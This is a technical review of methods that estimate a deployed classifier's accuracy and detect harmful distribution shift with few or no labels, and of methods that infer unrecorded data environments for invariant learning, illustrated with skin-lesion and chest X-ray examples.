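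Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption. Prediction alignment, for example, depends on disease being about as common as before. The table lists the main assumptions, along with the condition for methods that use some labels.

| Method | Assumption | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight old labelled cases to match the new inputs | P(y \| x) is the same, and the old data include every kind of new input | A new definition of the disease |
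| Reweight old labelled cases to match the new mix of diagnoses | P(x \| y) is the same | A new camera |
| Average the model's confidence | Confidence still matches accuracy | Overconfidence on unfamiliar images |
| Count low-confidence answers | Their share still equals the share of errors | Confident errors on a new group of patients |
| Measure disagreement between models | Models disagree more where they are less accurate | An error that all the models share |
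| Predict errors with a second model | False flags are no more common than before | Harmless inputs that resemble difficult ones |
| Track errors on labelled cases | The labelled cases represent the rest | Biopsies only of suspicious moles |

Real changes may fit none of the simple assumptions. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so both P(y) and P(x | y) change (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that faulty data can arrive at the same time as a new population.

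### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If a model gives its top answers an average probability of 85%, about 85% of them should be right. But modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues therefore propose average thresholded confidence, which uses confidence only to rank the answers:

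1. Run the model on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the share of answers equals that error rate.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled inputs. The share of answers below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, and its 100 least confident answers have a confidence below 0.62. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 230 of the next 1,000 photographs, the estimated accuracy is 77%. The method only requires the number of low-confidence answers to match the number of wrong answers, even if they aren't the same answers.

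On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, one form of the method estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 points for four other methods. It did much worse when familiar categories included kinds of object absent from the training data. On one such benchmark, its average error was 18.3 points, compared with 10.3 points when the kinds of object were familiar. The other methods had even larger errors on the unfamiliar kinds.

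Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to estimate. If 1% of moles are malignant, a model that calls every mole benign is 99% accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The adjusted scores can also be used to estimate measures such as sensitivity. In tests on six tasks, the tool reduced estimation errors by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining objects in images. The adjustment comes from old labelled data, so it can't correct for a change in the definition of a disease.

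Disagreement between models is another possible sign of trouble. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model whose last layer has many plausible versions instead of one. The monitor measures how often each version disagrees with the main model, and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement rate is higher than in nearly all samples of familiar data. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are medical records. The guarantee that it catches harmful changes and ignores harmless ones holds only under certain assumptions about the change. In the toy model's last row, every version that had learned to use x₁ would agree on the wrong answers.

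### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. This can be easier than predicting the correct answer. For example, an image classifier in one experiment did badly on blond men, and an error estimator only has to learn to recognise that group.

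Even so, the estimators were poor at predicting the exact size of errors, so the team uses each one only to separate large errors from small ones. Software tries many pairs of cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the predicted error, on labelled data that neither model trained on. It keeps the pairs for which at most 20% of the flagged cases have a small true error, then picks the pair that catches the largest share of the large errors.

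After deployment, the monitor counts the share of new inputs that the estimator flags, F. Let D₀ be the share of the labelled reference cases with false flags and H₀ the share with correct flags. The more sensitive of the team's two tests raises an alarm when

F − D₀ − statistical margins > H₀ + tolerance

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 reference cases have large errors. The estimator flags 900 cases, of which 720 have large errors (H₀ = 7.2%) and 180 do not (D₀ = 1.8%). If the estimator later flags 14% of inputs, subtracting D₀ makes the left side 12.2% before the margins. The monitor raises an alarm once it has seen enough inputs for the margins and tolerance to total less than five percentage points. The margins remain valid however often the monitor checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

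That guarantee holds only if false flags are no more common than in the reference data. If a new phone made the estimator flag an extra 5% of photographs that the model handles well, F would also reach 14%, and the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests, but an assessor can't check it without labels once the system is in use.

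In thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The team also tested natural changes by training models on one state's 2014 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applying them to other states and years. The method's alarms were reliable in this test, with only 2% false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful changes, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of safety.

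### Tracking errors when some labels arrive

A few labels remove the need to guess what kind of change has occurred. Podkopaev and Ramdas choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and call its average the risk. From labelled test data, they calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original risk. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment. With ε as the largest acceptable increase, the alarm rule is

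L_t > U + ε

Suppose the original error rate is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off when the new error rate is above 17.5% with high confidence. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, whatever kind of change occurs. However, an increase to 16% will probably never cause an alarm, even though it exceeds the tolerance. A larger test set would bring the upper bound closer to 10%, so the alarm could detect smaller increases.

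The changes that the method identifies as harmful may not be the ones people expect. When the team applied several distortions to pictures of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits within the picture consistently harmed the classifier, even though this was arguably the least disturbing distortion to a human eye. In another test with three levels of fog, only the thickest did consistent harm.

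Averaging since deployment makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. If the error rate stays at 10% for 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 30%, the average needs at least another 6,000 labelled cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case to reduce this delay, but this provides only the weaker of the two limits on false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the increase in risk is larger.

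Unlabelled inputs can make a small number of labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model supply provisional labels and use the true ones to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

risk = provisional risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − provisional risk) on labelled cases

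For example, suppose the provisional labels imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases they imply 11%, but the true rate is 16%. Adding this 5-point gap to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is bad, though a bad model makes it noisier.

One test of the combined monitor used an image classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step and increasing noise in the images. The average risk crossed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none during the test. In a test on a language model, the combined monitor took about 220 steps to detect the problem and the labels-only monitor about 250. The unlabelled data thus shortened the delay by about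 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, which is useful, but most of the information still came from the true labels.

### Two chest X-ray classifiers under 30 conditions

Badea and colleagues tested the difference between detectable, relevant and harmful changes on real neural networks. They applied two public chest X-ray classifiers, trained on data from different US sources, to images from a third. They altered the images in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, adding noise or rotating them, each at three levels of severity, which gave 30 conditions for each classifier.

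They first built an exact version of the toy model's zero-weight feature. Each classifier represents an X-ray internally as a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and its last layer calculates the outputs as Wh + b. The 18 outputs depend on only 11 independent combinations of the 1,024 numbers, so 1,013 independent directions have no effect on them. If δ is a change in one of these directions, Wδ = 0 and

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

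The team made three such changes of different sizes in each of the two classifiers. A monitor that applied maximum mean discrepancy to the internal representations raised an alarm for all six changes. The same kind of monitor on five of the outputs raised none. The six alarms correctly detected changes in the representations, but those changes didn't affect the classifiers' answers, since the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error.

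With the altered images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. In the median condition, about 87% of the internal change, measured by squared size, lay in directions that had no direct effect on the five outputs.

The output monitor can also miss changes that matter, so its lower rate does not make it the better monitor. When the team raised all five outputs by a fixed amount, the output monitor detected only three of the six changes. The representation monitor first compressed the 1,024 numbers to 64, and it missed all six changes designed to fall outside those 64.

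The team measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If a model gives a disease a probability of 0.8 and the patient has it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The team then checked which unlabelled signals could predict how much each condition would worsen the score. They fitted each signal on nine kinds of alteration in one classifier and tested it on the tenth kind in the other classifier.

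The shift in the average output probabilities predicted the rise in Brier score best, with an average error of 0.0068. Guessing the average rise from the other nine kinds of alteration gave an error of 0.0148. Neither signal from the internal representations was more accurate than that guess, although the representation monitor had detected nearly every condition.

The best signal for predicting harm depended on how harm was measured. A representation signal best predicted the loss of area under the curve (AUC), while the output-probability signal did 63% worse than guessing the average. The Brier score depends directly on the probabilities, so a shift in their average helps to predict it. AUC depends only on the ranking of patients and need not change when all the probabilities rise together. An assessor therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal.

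Both classifiers fell short of the study's own quality threshold, an average AUC of 0.75, with scores of 0.733 and 0.714. The team used them anyway, but disclosed the shortfall and made no claims about clinical safety. Two further classifiers that exceeded 0.75 gave a similar result. Representation monitors raised an alarm in 57 of 60 cases and output monitors in 36, and again only the representation monitors responded to changes that left the outputs intact. But all the image changes were artificial, and all the tests used the same collection of X-rays. The study's learned error estimator predicted harm poorly, but it explained less than a tenth of the variation in errors, so this was not a fair test of Amoukou and colleagues' method.

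Badea and colleagues suggest that staff should check the equipment and data after an alarm about representations alone. They suggest withdrawing a model only if there is evidence from its outputs or later labels, or if a rule agreed in advance calls for it.

### The price of a random sample

Proxies take very little time to compute. In Badea and colleagues' study, each signal took at most about 6 milliseconds for 200 X-rays once the classifier had processed them. Labeling requires experts' time, and *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* gives laborious annotation by radiologists as a reason to look for alternatives. The table shows how precisely a random sample estimates accuracy for a given amount of expert time, assuming the true accuracy is 90% and an expert needs three minutes per case.

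| Cases labelled | 95% margin of error | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 5 hours |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 20 hours |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | 80 hours |

Even the smallest sample, 100 random labels, compares well with a proxy because its margin of error is known. Its estimate is off by about 2.4 points on average, and that average is at most about 4 points whatever the true accuracy. A proxy can be more accurate than this, but average thresholded confidence was off by 0.8 points on one set of images and 18.3 on another, and an assessor can't tell from the unlabelled images which to expect.

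Random sampling works less well for rare diseases. If 1% of patients have a disease, 1,000 random cases will include only about ten patients with it. If the model finds nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Sampling the model's positive and negative answers separately is more efficient. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, they can be 95% confident that the AI misses disease in no more than about 1% of such X-rays. In a hospital with 10,000 "normal" results a month, that could still be up to about 100 missed cases a month.

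Ordinary work produces some labels. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports was a fairly common approach. Ten participants were not monitoring their AI, partly because many of their projects were still at an early stage. The comparison takes little extra work while radiologists still read every image, but if the AI starts to work alone, they will no longer write the reports it depends on.

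Labels that arise from routine care can also mislead. A monitor that uses only biopsy results tracks the model's errors on suspicious moles, and its statistical guarantee does not cover the moles that the app called harmless. A random sample avoids this problem if the people in it agree to an examination they may not need.

Kore and colleagues propose using input alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This saves money while the inputs are stable, but it would never trigger labelling if the correct answers changed and the inputs did not. A safer plan is to label a few random cases every week and more after an alarm. Twenty cases a week would take an expert an hour and provide about 1,000 labels a year. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which labels become wrong at random while the inputs stay the same. No input monitor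 could detect this, but a small labelled sample can estimate the model's new accuracy because it is a single number.

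## Inferring unrecorded data environments

A labelled sample can show that a skin classifier is wrong 15% of the time, but not whether the errors come mainly from one hospital, one phone or one season. To find out, an assessor has to know which data environment (the subset of data gathered under one set of conditions) each photograph belongs to. Kelly and colleagues could compare two Hologic machine models only because someone had recorded which machine took each mammogram.

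Records of the environment each data point came from are often missing. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) notes that they frequently get lost when people merge data from several sources, and that privacy constraints can prevent their collection. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, write that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that even when a dataset lists the device, hospital and department for every image, it may be unclear which of these should define the groups.

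Missing records also limit the ways to correct a model that relies on misleading features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one need a group label for every example, recording its correct answer and whether the misleading feature is present. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the groups from the data.

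### Features with a stable relation to the answer

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of photographs to the skin classifier's training data, and half of the moles at each are malignant. Staff tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them. The ruler is present with a malignant mole or absent with a benign one in 90% of photographs at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. For an irregular border, the figure is 75% at both hospitals.

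Across all the photographs, the ruler indicates the correct diagnosis 85% of the time, so ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, favours it over the border. A third hospital might use rulers mainly for harmless moles that it wants to follow over time. If the ruler indicates the correct diagnosis in only 10% of that hospital's photographs, a model that relies on the ruler will be wrong in 90% of them, while a model that relies on the border would still be right in 75%.

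Invariant learning trusts a feature only if its relation to the answer is the same in every data environment. Let Φ(x) be what the model extracts from input x, and let y be 1 for a malignant mole and 0 for a benign one. For any two data environments e₁ and e₂ and any extracted value h, the method requires

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

The ruler fails this test because 90% of moles with a ruler are malignant at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. The border passes, but a model that extracted nothing would pass too, so training must also reward accuracy.

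Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023) describe in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, does both. In its practical form it minimises

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the slope taken at w = 1

R^e is the average loss in data environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is a number that multiplies the model's scores. If the scores suit a data environment, scaling them slightly up or down does not reduce the loss there, so the slope ∇_w R^e is zero.

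A model that relies on the ruler would learn to give a probability of 85% to the diagnosis the ruler suggests. That probability is too low for hospital A and too high for hospital B. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slopes are −0.087 for hospital A and +0.087 for hospital B. They cancel out over the pooled photographs, so ordinary training leaves the model unchanged. IRM squares each slope before adding them, so its penalty is above zero. For a model that gives a probability of 75% to the diagnosis the border suggests, both slopes are zero.

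IRM may not help even with perfect records of the environments. Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison across image-classification tasks in which neither IRM nor other invariant methods consistently beat ordinary training.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

IRM has to know which photographs came from which hospital. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, makes up its own groups instead:

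1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way, then keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example i a soft assignment q_i(e), the probability that it belongs to group e. The experiments use two groups.
3. Adjust the assignments until the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible.
4. Keep the assignments fixed and train a new model from scratch to be invariant across the groups.

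With recorded data environments, the risk in e is the average loss over its n_e examples:

R^e(Φ) = (1/n_e) · Σ_{i in e} ℓ(Φ(x_i), y_i)

EIIL replaces membership with the soft assignments, where N is the number of training examples:

R̃^e(Φ, q) = (1/N) · Σ_i q_i(e) · ℓ(Φ(x_i), y_i)

Step 3 then searches for the assignments that make IRM's slope as steep as possible for the fixed reference model Φ̃:

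q* = arg max_q ‖∇_w R̃^e(w · Φ̃, q)‖, again at w = 1

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the unstable feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the examples in which that feature agrees with the answer from the rest. In the example, the ruler is always right in the larger group, which contains 85% of the photographs, and always wrong in the smaller one. The slope for each group has a magnitude of about 0.22, five times the 0.043 that the same formula gives for the real hospitals. If the border's errors are unrelated to the ruler's, the border is still right for 75% of the photographs in each group. The new model therefore drops the ruler and keeps the border.

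These groups serve their purpose in training, but they do not correspond to the hospitals. With 1,000 photographs from each hospital, the larger group would contain 900 from A and 800 from B, and the smaller group 100 from A and 200 from B. An assessor could therefore learn little from a photograph's group about which hospital it came from.

The standard test of such methods, Colored MNIST, has the same structure as the ruler example. The model must predict whether a handwritten digit is below five. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, because the designers flipped a quarter of the labels. Its colour matches the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of the other and only 10% of the test set.

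| Method | Uses the recorded data environments | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL | No | 73.7% | 68.4% |

EIIL came close to the best possible test accuracy of 75%. Its 2.9-point lead over IRM is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but it fits the theory, since the inferred groups differ more sharply than the recorded ones.

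On more realistic data, the gains were smaller. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, about 269,000 of them for training, that a model must classify as toxic or not. Models trained in the ordinary way do badly on comments that mention certain identity groups. EIIL raised accuracy for the worst group from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. A method that was given the recorded groups reached 69.8% for the worst group. In this experiment, EIIL used a shortcut to save time, and its two groups turned out to be the comments the reference model classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly.

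### How much the results owe to recorded groups

Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods on CivilComments using the worst group's accuracy on validation data, which requires a record of the groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports how EIIL performs with and without such a record. In the Waterbirds test, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, although most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. EIIL's accuracy for the worst group was 78.7% when the validation data recorded the groups and 64.5% when it didn't, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, EIIL's worst-group accuracy fell from 77.8% to 41.7% without the record.

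An ordinary validation set doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reference model. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) tried EIIL on Waterbirds with reference models at different stages of training. A reference model trained for 500 steps led to a validation accuracy of 95.8%, and one trained for 100 steps led to 94.7%. A developer going by these figures would pick the 500-step model, but the two models led to markedly different results on the changed test data. EIIL tends to fail when the reference model fits Waterbirds too well, because the model then learns about the birds as well as the backgrounds.

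Creager and colleagues demonstrated this weakness themselves by varying the share of labels they flipped in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the reference model used colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor and the reference model used it. EIIL then built groups in which shape looked unreliable, and the new model learned to ignore shape, the stable feature, even though ordinary training would have worked well.

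### Identical data with different stable features

A better search method cannot remove this weakness, because pooled data may not contain the information required for the search. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact example, which the two hospitals can illustrate.

Suppose first that the border is the stable sign. It is wrong in 20% of photographs at both hospitals, while the ruler is wrong in 10% at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. Then suppose the ruler is the stable sign. It is wrong in 20% of photographs at both hospitals, while the border is wrong in 10% at A and 30% at B. In both cases, the two signs' errors are independent within each hospital, and their error rates are the same for malignant and benign moles. The table shows the counts for 1,000 photographs from each hospital.

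| | Both signs correct | Only the border correct | Only the ruler correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Border stable:** hospital A | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 |
| Both hospitals together | 1,280 | 320 | 320 | 80 |
| **Ruler stable:** hospital A | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 560 | 140 | 240 | 60 |
| Both hospitals together | 1,280 | 320 | 320 | 80 |

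With the hospital records, anyone can see which sign has the same error rate at both hospitals. Without them, only the totals remain, and these are identical in the two cases. A learning method then receives the same data in both cases and has no basis for choosing differently, so it must fail in at least one. A million more photographs would only make the estimates of those totals more precise.

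The argument does not depend on the two signs being equally accurate overall, as they are in the example. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which the first feature is right 75% of the time and the second 85%. The same data could arise if the first is stable while the second varies between 80% and 90%, or if the second is stable while the first varies between 70% and 80%. The paper also proves that, for any mixed data of this kind, a different process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

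They then tested it with MCOLOR, a counterpart to Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and shape is the misleading one. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST (shape stable) | MCOLOR (colour stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with recorded data environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did not detect which feature was stable. It discarded colour in both datasets, which was correct for one but led to very poor results on the other. Only IRM, which used the recorded environments, worked on both.

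### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues get around the impossibility by using extra information that is easier to obtain than a full record, such as the date or place of each observation. Their method, ZIN, divides the examples into groups using only this auxiliary variable, Z. Like EIIL, it looks for the division that makes unstable features most visible, but it can't sort the examples by their answers.

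If hospital A's photographs mostly date from 2019 and hospital B's from 2022, splitting them by date nearly separates them by hospital. Only one of the two features, the ruler or the border, then has an error rate that differs between the groups, so the two cases in the table can be told apart.

Two conditions have to hold. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y once X is known, and let ρ(Z) be a division into groups based on Z. With X_v for the stable features and X_s for any unstable one, the conditions are:

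H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ

H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | X_s) for at least one division ρ

The first condition means that Z adds no information about the answer once the stable features are known. The second means that Z must make every unstable feature detectable. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to find the stable features. In the hospital example, a change in the definition of malignancy in 2021 would break the first condition, because the date would then help to predict the diagnosis even among moles that look the same.

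In a test on house prices, the training data covered houses built from 1900 to 1950, the test data covered houses built later, and Z was the year of construction. ZIN's average squared error was 0.334, compared with 0.476 for ordinary training and 0.446 for IRM with hand-made ten-year groups. In a test on CelebA, the task was to detect a smile, and gender was the misleading feature. ZIN did not receive the gender labels. Its worst accuracy was 47.6% with one other attribute as Z, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

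A poor choice of the auxiliary variable Z reduces ZIN's benefit. In one test, models were trained to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and then tested in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z but 62.5% with climate, because climate helps predict whether land is grass or forest. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, scored 64.8%, and ordinary training scored 58.3%.

### Consistent strength

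Chen and colleagues object that auxiliary information is often unavailable and that nobody can verify ZIN's requirements without further assumptions. They propose "variation consistency", which requires the same feature, whether stable or unstable, to be the better guide in every data environment. This rules out the hospital table, where the ruler is a better guide than the border at one hospital and a worse one at the other.

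They write that the assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but the numbers don't support this. In both versions of that example, the second feature is the better guide in every data environment. Both versions are therefore consistent with the assumption, so it cannot determine on its own which feature is stable.

GALA, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses an assistant model for this purpose. It works on graphs, which are networks of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. GALA trains the assistant in the ordinary way, separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across both sets. The proof requires the unstable parts to differ completely between the two sets, and whether they do depends on how the assistant makes its mistakes.

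In the team's tests, GALA scored 72.5% on artificial graphs where the stable part was right 70% of the time and the unstable part 90%. Ordinary training scored 42.7% and EIIL 39.7%. GALA also led on real drug data, but by less. In one test it scored 77.6% and ordinary training 76.4%.

### What an assessor can check

Each way around the impossibility replaces the missing records with an assumption, and an assessor can check only part of it.

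| Assumption | Partial check without the records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The auxiliary variable exposes unstable features and says nothing more about the answer | Ask how staff collected the data, and test whether a suspected shortcut varies with date or place | Whether the stable relation varies with it too |
| The same kind of feature is the better guide in every data environment | Measure how good a guide each known feature is in the pooled data | How good a guide it is in each data environment |
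| The reference model relies on the unstable feature | Edit a suspected shortcut out of some photographs and see whether the model's answers change | Shortcuts that nobody suspected |

Pezeshki and colleagues explain that the checks stop there because testing whether inferred groups leave the stable relation intact requires knowing the stable feature, which the method is supposed to find.

Subject knowledge can still settle whether a feature is a shortcut. Dermatologists know that a ruler does not make a mole malignant, so if removing rulers from photographs changes a model's answers, they can call the ruler a shortcut without statistical proof. The method helps by drawing attention to the ruler, but it is the dermatologists who judge that the ruler is misleading.

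### EDNIL and XRM

Later methods try to reduce the dependence on a suitable reference model. EDNIL, from Huang and colleagues, trains a network with several output branches, or heads, each of which learns its own relation between inputs and answers. An example tends to go to the head that predicts its answer best:

P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓ_e/τ) / Σ_{e′} exp(−ℓ_{e′}/τ)

Here ℓ_e is the loss of head e on that example, and τ controls how strongly the assignment favours one group. Training alternates between this model and a second one, which learns to be invariant across the groups. The second model also influences the groups, because EDNIL penalises divisions in which that model's loss varies from group to group.

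Another penalty keeps the network from grouping examples by answer alone. If one group contained every malignant mole and the other every benign one, the group would determine the answer, and even the best feature would seem to relate differently to the answer in each group. In a test on altered US census data, EDNIL's accuracy under a reversed correlation was 77.5% with this penalty and 41.3% without it, which is about the same as ordinary training.

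On Waterbirds, EDNIL's accuracy for the worst group was 78.6%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training, 68.6% for EIIL and 83.2% for IRM with ideal groups. The gain over ordinary training was smaller on SNLI, in which a model judges how two sentences relate. The people who wrote the SNLI examples often gave the answer away through careless wording. On sentences where this clue misleads, EDNIL scored 54.5% and ordinary training 52.6%.

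XRM, from Pezeshki and colleagues, deliberately makes its reference models worse. It trains two classifiers, the twins, on random halves of the data. Each twin also classifies the half it doesn't train on. If it confidently gives a wrong answer there, XRM will probably replace the correct label with that wrong answer in its sibling's training data. With n classes and a confidence of p, the probability of replacement is

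(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1)

For two classes and a confidence of 90%, this is 0.4 × 2 = 80%. The twins so reinforce each other's reliance on whatever is easiest to learn. XRM then splits the examples into two groups, one with every example that at least one twin misclassifies and one with the rest.

XRM selects the settings that replace the most labels, so even tuning requires no recorded groups. Combined with a training method that concentrates on the worst group, it reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on four standard datasets. Human-recorded groups gave about the same result, and training without groups gave roughly 67%. On five collections of images from different sources, XRM's groups were usually nearly as useful as recorded ones, but on DomainNet, accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's groups and 42.0% with the recorded ones.

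The impossibility argument applies to XRM too. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the two versions where shape was stable, XRM scored 71% and 82%, while ordinary training scored 37% and 67%. In the two where colour was stable, XRM scored 40% and 57%, while ordinary training scored 75% and 85%. XRM works if the misleading feature is easier to learn than the stable one. This is a reasonable assumption for many photographs, since a network can learn a background colour more easily than the shape of a wing, but it can't be confirmed from the training data.

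An assessor can still use the groups to decide what to examine. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has no recorded data environments. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to it, the planes that the twins classified correctly mostly had blue sky behind them, and the deer stood in green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical. An assessor can see from such samples that background might matter, then test the model on new pictures with other backgrounds.

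Accuracy within an inferred group can't replace that test. XRM's second group contains only examples that a twin got wrong, so a similar model will almost inevitably do badly on it, even if no hospital, camera or season produces worse results.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Inference seems more promising for data that arrive as sequences. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* introduces DynaInfer, a method for systems that change over time according to some rule. It assigns each sequence to the network that predicts it with the smallest loss, retrains each network on the sequences assigned to it, and repeats. The assignments quickly converged to the true data environments, and the resulting models sometimes did better than models trained with manual assignments. A sequence contains many measurements governed by one rule, so it probably contains much more information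 about its origin than a single photograph and a diagnosis.

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) starts from the usual premise that some representation of the input has the same relation to the answer in every environment. Its mathematical guarantees don't rely on this premise. They therefore apply more widely, but by Lin and colleagues' argument they can't ensure that the method will find the stable features.

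Complete records would not always be enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that invariant learning needs data environments that differ sufficiently. If the ruler were right in 85% of photographs at both hospitals, even unlimited data with perfect records could not expose it. For a simplified model with bell-curve data, the number of examples needed from each data environment is proportional to

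k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where k of the d dimensions are stable, |E| is the number of data environments and γ measures how strongly the unstable features vary between them. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of data environments halves the number needed from each, so the total stays the same unless the new ones add variety.

In one simulation, the method identified 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6. In a separate comparison, collecting ten times as many examples raised the share identified only from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also prove, under a plausible but unproven assumption about computational difficulty, that some problems would take impractically long to solve even with enough data.

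They suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the answer in every data environment, then taking the difference between the highest and lowest correlations. If the median of these differences across features is small, more varied data will usually help more than additional data of the same kind. This diagnostic is much less informative for groups inferred by EIIL or XRM, because these methods choose groups whose correlations differ.

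Diaz and colleagues avoid inferring groups. Their method, MaskGen, outlines organs and other structures in three-dimensional medical scans. It gives the model both the original scan and a set of features that change little between scanners, and hides some of these inputs at random during training so that the model can't depend on the scan alone. Training on the stable features alone worked no better than training on original scans with heavy artificial variation. The team also shows mathematically that discarding everything unstable can hurt performance, because at a given hospital the unstable part may contain information about the answer that the stable part lacks. MaskGen improved results across changes of scanner type, site and disease, but an assessor can't use it to find out where each scan came from.

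### Recognising a new data environment in use

The inference methods described so far all divide training data into groups. An assessor who monitors a deployed system needs to know whether today's photographs come from conditions that the training data did not cover, and can rarely tell this from the inferred groups.

EIIL learns a separate environment assignment for each training example and has no rule for assigning new ones. Huang and colleagues use EDNIL's inference network only during training, and its formula requires each example's correct answer. XRM's rule can assign examples outside the training data, but it needs their correct answers to determine whether the twins were wrong, so the skin app would have to wait for the biopsy.

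ZIN is a partial exception. It assigns examples by date, place or another auxiliary variable, so it could place a new photograph in a group immediately. But its assignment probabilities always add up to 1 over the groups it already has, so a photograph from a third hospital would be assigned to one of the old groups, or partly to each, however different the hospital was.

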